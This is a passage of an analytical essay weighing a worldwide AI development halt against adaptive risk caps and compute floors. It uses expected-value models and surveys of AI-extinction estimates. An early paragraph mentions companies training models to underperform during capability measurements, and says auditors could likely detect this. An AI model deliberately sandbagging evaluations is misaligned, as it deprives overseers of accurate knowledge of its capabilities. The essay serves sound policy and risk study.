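A regulator who doesn't know how people will learn about a technology's dangers could change the rules as evidence arrives. According to Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2026 paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, one such rule, an adaptive speed limit, gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning about those dangers. In their model, a firm can learn both by developing the technology and by waiting.

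A halt makes sense if people learn mainly by waiting, but it blocks learning if they learn mainly by building. Someone who doesn't know which is true has a reason to prefer an adjustable limit, which might start at or near zero. The compute floors could work this way. The AI Futures Project wants governments to measure the capabilities of companies' internal models and raise or lower the floors accordingly. Companies might train models to perform badly when measured, but the group thinks auditors could probably detect this.

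The monthly risk cap would adapt more directly. Under a perfect cap, companies would have to stop whenever the danger was too high and could resume when it fell, so a separate halt would add nothing. If safety research proved difficult, the cap would amount to a long halt. Gan estimates that a cap of about 1.6% a month for each of three companies would delay development by 12 months if safety research is as productive as assumed, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. If it is less than 57% as productive as assumed, no rule can both keep to this cap and limit the delay to a year.

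A cap of 1% a month also allows a large total risk. If three companies each ran a 1% risk every month for 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be about 60%. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its figure is enormously high by the standards of aviation, where American regulators allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. It chose 1% as a level the United States might achieve alone without losing its lead over China.

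Supporters of a halt can also object that nobody can measure the risk a cap is meant to limit. Assessors would have to distinguish a company that poses a 1% risk over the next month from one that poses a 5% risk, when the kind of event in question has never happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasts of extinction apply fully here. The AI Futures Project accepts that such assessments are subjective, that companies would put pressure on the assessors, and that a hostile government could use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. It also notes that METR's existing report on the risks at frontier companies contains no numerical estimates. Inspectors can check much more easily whether a company is training new models, which is an advantage of the halt.

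Governments would need some judgment of the risk to know when to lift a halt, so supporters who think nobody can estimate the risk well enough to run a cap need to explain how anyone would know it was safe to resume. Part of the answer is that a halt gives assessors years to study one question, while a cap would require new estimates every month for systems that kept changing. Overestimating the danger during a halt would also only prolong the halt, while underestimating it under a cap would let companies go on taking the risk.

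## Does the asymmetry survive once the halt's own risks have numbers?

Supporters could include a halt's own risks in the same calculation as the risk from AI. The basic condition for a halt, (p − q)V > D, assumes that every halt holds and that no halt does permanent damage. Without those assumptions, a halt has to meet a stricter condition, and nobody has published estimates for several of the numbers in it.

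### A halt that holds

Let h be the chance that the halt itself ruins the future, for example through a nuclear war over enforcement, a dictatorship that nobody can remove, or a ban that nobody ever lifts. Suppose that each of these is worth zero, like a catastrophe. After a halt, the good future arrives only if the halt ruins nothing and the AI that people build afterwards is safe, which has a chance of (1 − h)(1 − q). Without a halt the chance is 1 − p. Ignoring delay, the halt is better when

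h < (p − q)/(1 − q)

| Risk without a halt (p) | Risk after a halt (q) | Halt is better if h is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | about 2% |
| 20% | 10% | about 11% |
| 75% | 8% | about 73% |

In the first row, a halt lowers risk by two percentage points, so a 2% chance that it ends in permanent dictatorship is enough to cancel the benefit. The last row uses the 8% from Gan's plan of learning first and developing later. In that row, continuing has a 75% chance of ruining the future, so a halt could be the better choice even if it were more likely than not to ruin the future too.

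The limit on h depends on the starting risk as well as on the size of the reduction. A cut from 5% to 3% allows an h of about 2%, but a cut from 92% to 90% allows 20%. The difference arises because a halt that ruins the future does extra harm only if AI would otherwise have gone well afterwards, and someone who puts q at 90% thinks that is unlikely.

In supporters' table of four outcomes, only continuing can end in permanent loss. Once h, the probability that a halt ends in permanent loss, is above zero, both choices can. The argument that "extinction is forever" then no longer settles the matter, because a dictatorship could also be permanent, and the choice depends on which loss is more likely. Someone who says that people can always build superintelligence later is in effect claiming that h is small, and has to defend that claim like any other estimate.

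Supporters of a halt keep part of their advantage, because many of a halt's bad results would not last. If a worldwide halt had a 10% chance of producing a global dictatorship, and one such dictatorship in ten never ended, this would add only one percentage point to h. The same reasoning doesn't lower the risk from an AI takeover if supporters are right that nobody could win back control from a far more capable opponent. But the reduction for a halt is smaller on a person-affecting view, since a dictatorship that lasts 60 years is permanent for most people now alive.

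A permanent ban may still leave a world worth something. Someone who thinks a world without superintelligence is half as good as one with it should count a 10% chance of a permanent ban as five percentage points of h, while someone who wants humanity to settle other galaxies should count nearly all ten.

### Adding the chance of failure

An attempt at a halt may also fail. With s as the chance that it produces a halt that holds, and f as the risk that a failed attempt adds, the full condition is

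s[(1 − h)(1 − q) − (1 − p)] − (1 − s)f > D/V

D is now the expected cost of delay, since a failed attempt may delay AI very little.

Suppose that p is 20%, q is 10% and h is 5%. A halt that holds raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 85.5%, a gain of 5.5 percentage points. If the attempt has a 50% chance of success, it no longer raises the overall chance of a good future once f reaches 5.5 points, even before counting delay. That threshold is about 1.8 points if the chance of success is 25%, and 16.5 points if it is 75%.

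Stricter enforcement probably raises both s and h, so a stricter treaty isn't always better. If p is still 20%, q is still 10%, and a failed attempt adds two points of risk, a mild treaty with a 30% chance of holding, and a 1% chance of ruining the future if it holds, lowers total risk by about 1.3 points. A strict treaty with a 70% chance of holding, and an 8% chance of ruining the future if it holds, lowers it by about 1.4. The strict treaty is more than twice as likely to hold, but its extra danger cancels almost all of that benefit.

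### Estimates of the risk without a halt

The most widely quoted figures for p come from AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers. In 2023 it asked 2,778 researchers several versions of a question about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the version about how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer from 1,321 people was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart say in the peer-reviewed report of the survey that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

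AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. The Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues, and that about 10% replied. Among the 1,580 people whose answers AI Impacts analysed, the median estimate of the risk was 10%, twice the 2023 figure, and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from frontier companies, which publish less than they used to.

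Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, notes that a quarter of the researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That disagreement is a reason to use the mean in an expected-value calculation. An outsider who trusts every respondent equally would get about 18%, though a minority with very high estimates accounts for much of it.

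Researchers' forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Those in the 2024 survey gave 2042 as the date by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Since two descriptions of nearly the same event produced dates 56 years apart, it would be unwise to rely on the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk.

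The survey answers also aren't quite estimates of p, the risk if nobody halts. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. Suppose a researcher answers 10%, expects a halt with a 30% chance, and thinks the risk after a halt would be 4%. Their estimate of p is then about 12.6%. The correction is larger for someone who is optimistic mainly because they expect strict regulation.

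Another reader argued in the opposite direction that much of the probability people don't put on extinction may be probability that AI never becomes superhuman. If so, the risk of extinction once somebody builds a superintelligence is higher than 10%. But the p to compare with h has to include the cases in which AI stalls, because governments that impose a halt take on its dangers even if AI would have stalled anyway.

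Forecasters and AI experts have given very different estimates of the risk from AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of *Forecasting Existential Risks* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, that brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The superforecasters' median chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was about 2%, and the AI experts' was 12%. For extinction by AI, the medians were about 0.4% and 3%.

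In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, 22 people who disagreed about the risk discussed it together, but the gap between the two sides did not close. The concerned group, all experts in the subject, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Superforecasters have earned trust on questions that resolve within a year or two, but it isn't clear how much of that skill carries over to an event that has never happened.

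The Forecasting Research Institute also surveyed a larger panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026 for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. It asked for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people if progress is slow and if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI remains a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

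| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

A catastrophe on this scale is milder than extinction in one way, since most people could survive it. This category also excludes a loss of control that kills few people, which p includes.

Some people closer to the technology are more worried than the median researcher, whose 10% has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was not unreasonable, but International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*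 (2026) also quotes him as saying, "Nobody knows how to estimate it."

The 75% in the first table is the AI Futures Project's figure for a full-speed takeoff. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also cites the forecasting group Samotsvety, which in 2022 gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100. Roussel and colleagues settled on 15% for their racing model because median estimates of extinction risk are around 5%, while a large minority of researchers see at least a 10% chance of outcomes such as a permanent loss of control.

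Estimates of the risk depend at least as much on who is asked as on when they are asked. At a public event at Harvard about existential risk from AI, the audience's mean estimate before the discussion was 50.5%. The organisers had changed the question slightly, but *Views on AI Existential Risk* also attributes the difference to the kind of people who attend such events. The same caution applies to estimates from AI safety researchers, who chose the work partly because they were worried, and from people who chose to build AI because they weren't.

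### How much would a halt lower it?

No survey has asked researchers how dangerous AI would be if people built it after a ten-year halt, so q has not been measured. The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios provide the closest estimate. If rapid progress stands for continuing and slow progress for a halt, p is 10%, q is 2%, and h could be as high as 8% before the halt became the riskier choice.

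The fall from 10% to 2% overstates the benefit of a halt. In the slow scenario AI is weak in 2030, but it could still become powerful by 2060 or 2110, so part of the fall is risk postponed beyond 2100, which the forecast doesn't cover. The slow scenario also has no inspectors, banned research or overhang, as a world under a halt could. Still, optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt, and the time to adapt is the main thing a halt would change.

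A rough substitute is the AI Futures Project's guess that strict risk assessments could cut the risk from 75% to 40%. On Gan's cumulative hazard scale, that is a fall from 1.386 to 0.511, which leaves 37% of the hazard. The next table assumes that a halt would reduce everyone's estimate of the hazard by the same proportion.

| Whose estimate | p | q | Halt is better if h is below |
|---|---|---|---|
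| AI Futures Project, full-speed takeoff | 75% | 40% | 58% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | 25% | 10% | 17% |
| Concerned experts in the 22-person project | 20% | 8% | 13% |
| Median AI researcher, 2024 | 10% | 4% | 6% |
| Median AI researcher, 2023 | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Sceptics in the 22-person project | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.08% |

On these assumptions, the middle half of the researchers, whose estimates run from 1% to 25%, could tolerate an h between about 0.6% and 17%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 17% could accept an h of about 11%, while someone who puts it at 2% could accept only about 1.3%. These two estimates therefore don't call for very similar policies on a halt, as one of Hanania's readers thinks they do, though that may be true of safety research, which carries little danger of its own.

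All the figures in the last two columns depend on a guess about how productive safety research would be. If it were only a tenth as productive as Gan assumes, a year's pause would reduce the 75% risk only to 72%, and the largest acceptable h would fall from 58% to about 11%. If research achieved nothing, a halt would be a mistake for everyone in the table at any h.

### Estimates of the halt's own risk

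Nobody has published an estimate of h, and the models that favour a halt mostly leave it out. Roussel and his co-authors treat a full pause as perfectly safe, and Gan counts only the danger from AI. A reader can still put limits on some parts of h.

Background risk is the most studied part of the halt's risk. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) puts the existential risk per century at one in 30 from engineered pandemics and about one in 1,000 from nuclear war. If the pandemic risk is the same each year, a decade-long halt exposes people to about 0.3 percentage points of it. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave lower estimates. Their median chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was about 1%, including roughly 0.4 points from AI, which leaves less than 0.1 points a decade from other causes.

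Background risk during a halt would use up the allowance of two percentage points in the first table after about 60 years on Ord's figures, and after more than two centuries on the superforecasters'. Both estimates assume that good AI would have removed all of the background risk. Background risk is therefore a fairly small part of h for a halt of ten or twenty years, but it would matter to the sceptics in the 22-person project, who could tolerate only 0.08%.

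The 2026 panel casts some doubt on the idea that rapid AI progress would make other disasters less likely. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about five points for everything else. Under slow progress, the experts put the AI risk at 2% and attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI, which again leaves about five points for everything else. Splitting medians this way is crude, but opponents of a halt who cite pandemics and nuclear war need the non-AI risk to be clearly higher under slow progress than under rapid progress.

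The risk of war over enforcement is harder to estimate. Suppose a halt made nuclear war ten times as likely for 20 years. On Ord's figure, this would add only about 0.2 points of existential risk, because he thinks humanity would almost certainly recover. In 2022, superforecasters estimated a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. A tenfold increase for 20 years would add around nine points. If one such war in ten permanently ruined civilisation, h would rise by nearly a point. People who care mainly about those alive today should count most of those nine points.

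The usual starting point for totalitarian risk is the economist Bryan Caplan's essay *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Caplan offered a guess of 5% for the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. His guess dropped to 0.1% if the number of independent countries never fell, and rose to 25% if it fell to one.

Caplan's conditional figures are more useful here than his overall one. A treaty would not reduce the number of countries, and allowing nuclear inspectors has not made Germany or Japan less independent. But the worldwide body that Dean Ball fears would be closer to a single government. Even a 25% risk over a thousand years is only about 2.5 percentage points a century, spread evenly. However, the danger would probably be greatest just after such a body gained its powers, and Caplan was writing before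 AI could read everyone's messages.

Newer estimates suggest that continuing AI development carries a similar danger. The 2026 panel gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, who gave the centralisation of power through AI more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even if people took practical precautions. The survey defined a catastrophe as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so this figure doesn't estimate the chance of permanent dictatorship.

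The limit on h rises if continuing can also ruin the future through war or dictatorship. In the first case, where p is 5% and q is 3%, suppose there is also a 2% chance that continuing ends in permanent dictatorship under human rulers. The halt is then better as long as h is below about 4%, rather than 2%. If AI would help dictators more than inspectors would, a halt could even lower the total risk of dictatorship.

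The chance that nobody ever lifts the halt has the widest range of any part of h. In the earlier example of votes every five years, it was zero if the chance of lifting the halt stayed constant and 58% if that chance halved at each vote. An h of 58% would rule out a halt for almost everyone in the last table. Barnett's estimate of 10% to 50% is the chance of an indefinite pause, and most such pauses would presumably end. If one in 20 never did, that would add between 0.5 and 2.5 percentage points to h, which is more than background risk adds in a decade.

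### Success, failure and warnings

There are no published estimates of s or f for a worldwide halt. The 2026 panel put the chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds at 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. The forecasts suggest that governments are willing to act, but a worldwide halt would be much harder than delaying one product because every government would have to stop all frontier training for years.

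Even the sign of f is uncertain. Someone who has no idea whether a failed attempt helps or hurts might set f at zero, in which case s affects only the size of the gain. Zero seems reasonable for a campaign that never gets as far as a treaty, but much too optimistic for an agreement between two nuclear powers that breaks down after one of them cheats.

The panel also provides a rough estimate related to w, the chance that takeoff gives no usable warning. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, and superforecasters gave 70%. The experts gave such an event, if it happens, a 25% chance of coming by 2031 and a 50% chance of coming by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031 and 31% by 2035.

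If takeoff starts around 2030, as the AI Futures Project's members expect, an accident of that size probably won't happen first. Anyone planning to wait for one should therefore put w well above one half. Governments might respond to a smaller incident, but the break-in at Hugging Face did not lead any of them to halt training. Some of the panel expected warning events to lead to protective laws before AI killed a tenth of humanity. They could still be right if the accidents came during a slow takeoff.

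### Who should favour a halt?

The next table combines all the numbers for seven readers. The last column shows how much attempting a halt changes the chance of a good future, before subtracting anything for delay.

| What the reader believes | p | q | h | s | f | Attempt a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is very dangerous, and a treaty is a long shot | 75% | 40% | 10% | 20% | 2% | Yes, +4.2 points |
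| The median researcher is right, and a halt would be mild | 10% | 4% | 1% | 50% | 1% | Yes, +2.0 |
| The median researcher is right, but the enforcers are dangerous | 10% | 4% | 7% | 50% | 1% | No, −0.9 |
| AI is dangerous, and a treaty has an even chance | 20% | 10% | 5% | 50% | 2% | Yes, +1.8 |
| AI is dangerous, but a treaty would probably collapse | 20% | 10% | 5% | 25% | 4% | No, −1.6 |
| Catastrophe is nearly certain, and time would not help | 90% | 90% | 1% | 50% | 0% | No, slightly negative |
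| The sceptics are right about AI | 0.12% | 0.04% | 0.5% | 50% | 0% | No, −0.2 |

The second and third readers hold the same views about AI but disagree about the inspectors, and a six-point difference in h is enough to reverse the answer. The fourth and fifth also agree about AI, and about how dangerous a successful halt would be, but only one of them trusts the treaty to last. Arguing about whether AI is dangerous would not change the mind of any of these four readers.

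This may help explain what AI researchers want. In the 2024 survey, half the respondents gave at least a 10% chance of disaster. Asked about the next five years, 34% preferred a slower pace than the present one, 29% preferred the present pace, and 34% wanted a faster one. The share in favour of a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9% in a year. Few respondents could have thought that p is tiny. Many must have doubted that slowing down would lower it much, or have put a high value on what AI would bring in the meantime.

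Delay matters most to readers who count only people alive today. At the earlier break-even rate of about 0.8 points a year, the second and fourth readers could accept a halt of up to about five years, but only if the whole fall in risk happened within that time. For the fourth reader, that means halving the danger in five years. On Bostrom's 2003 view, delay does almost no harm, and both readers should attempt a halt even if it lasted decades, provided h did not rise with the halt's length.

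That proviso is probably false, since most of the ways a halt could ruin the future become more likely the longer it lasts. Suppose the fourth reader's h, which is 5% after 25 years, grows by 0.2 points a year. At 50 years it would be 10%, and a halt that held would raise the chance of a good future by only one point. If the halt were as likely to fail as to hold, and f were two points, it would no longer be worth attempting. So even someone who gives no weight to delay has a reason to prefer a halt with a time limit.

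The answer can also change as people learn more. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports restraining AI and argues that even limited or temporary success could do a lot of good, but accepts that the trade-offs may count against the kinds of restraint actually available. Treaty drafters can change some of the numbers. A fixed end date makes a permanent ban less likely, and inspectors who may look only at chips have less power to abuse. If terms like these cut h from 7% to 1%, the third reader in the table would have the second reader's numbers and should support the attempt.
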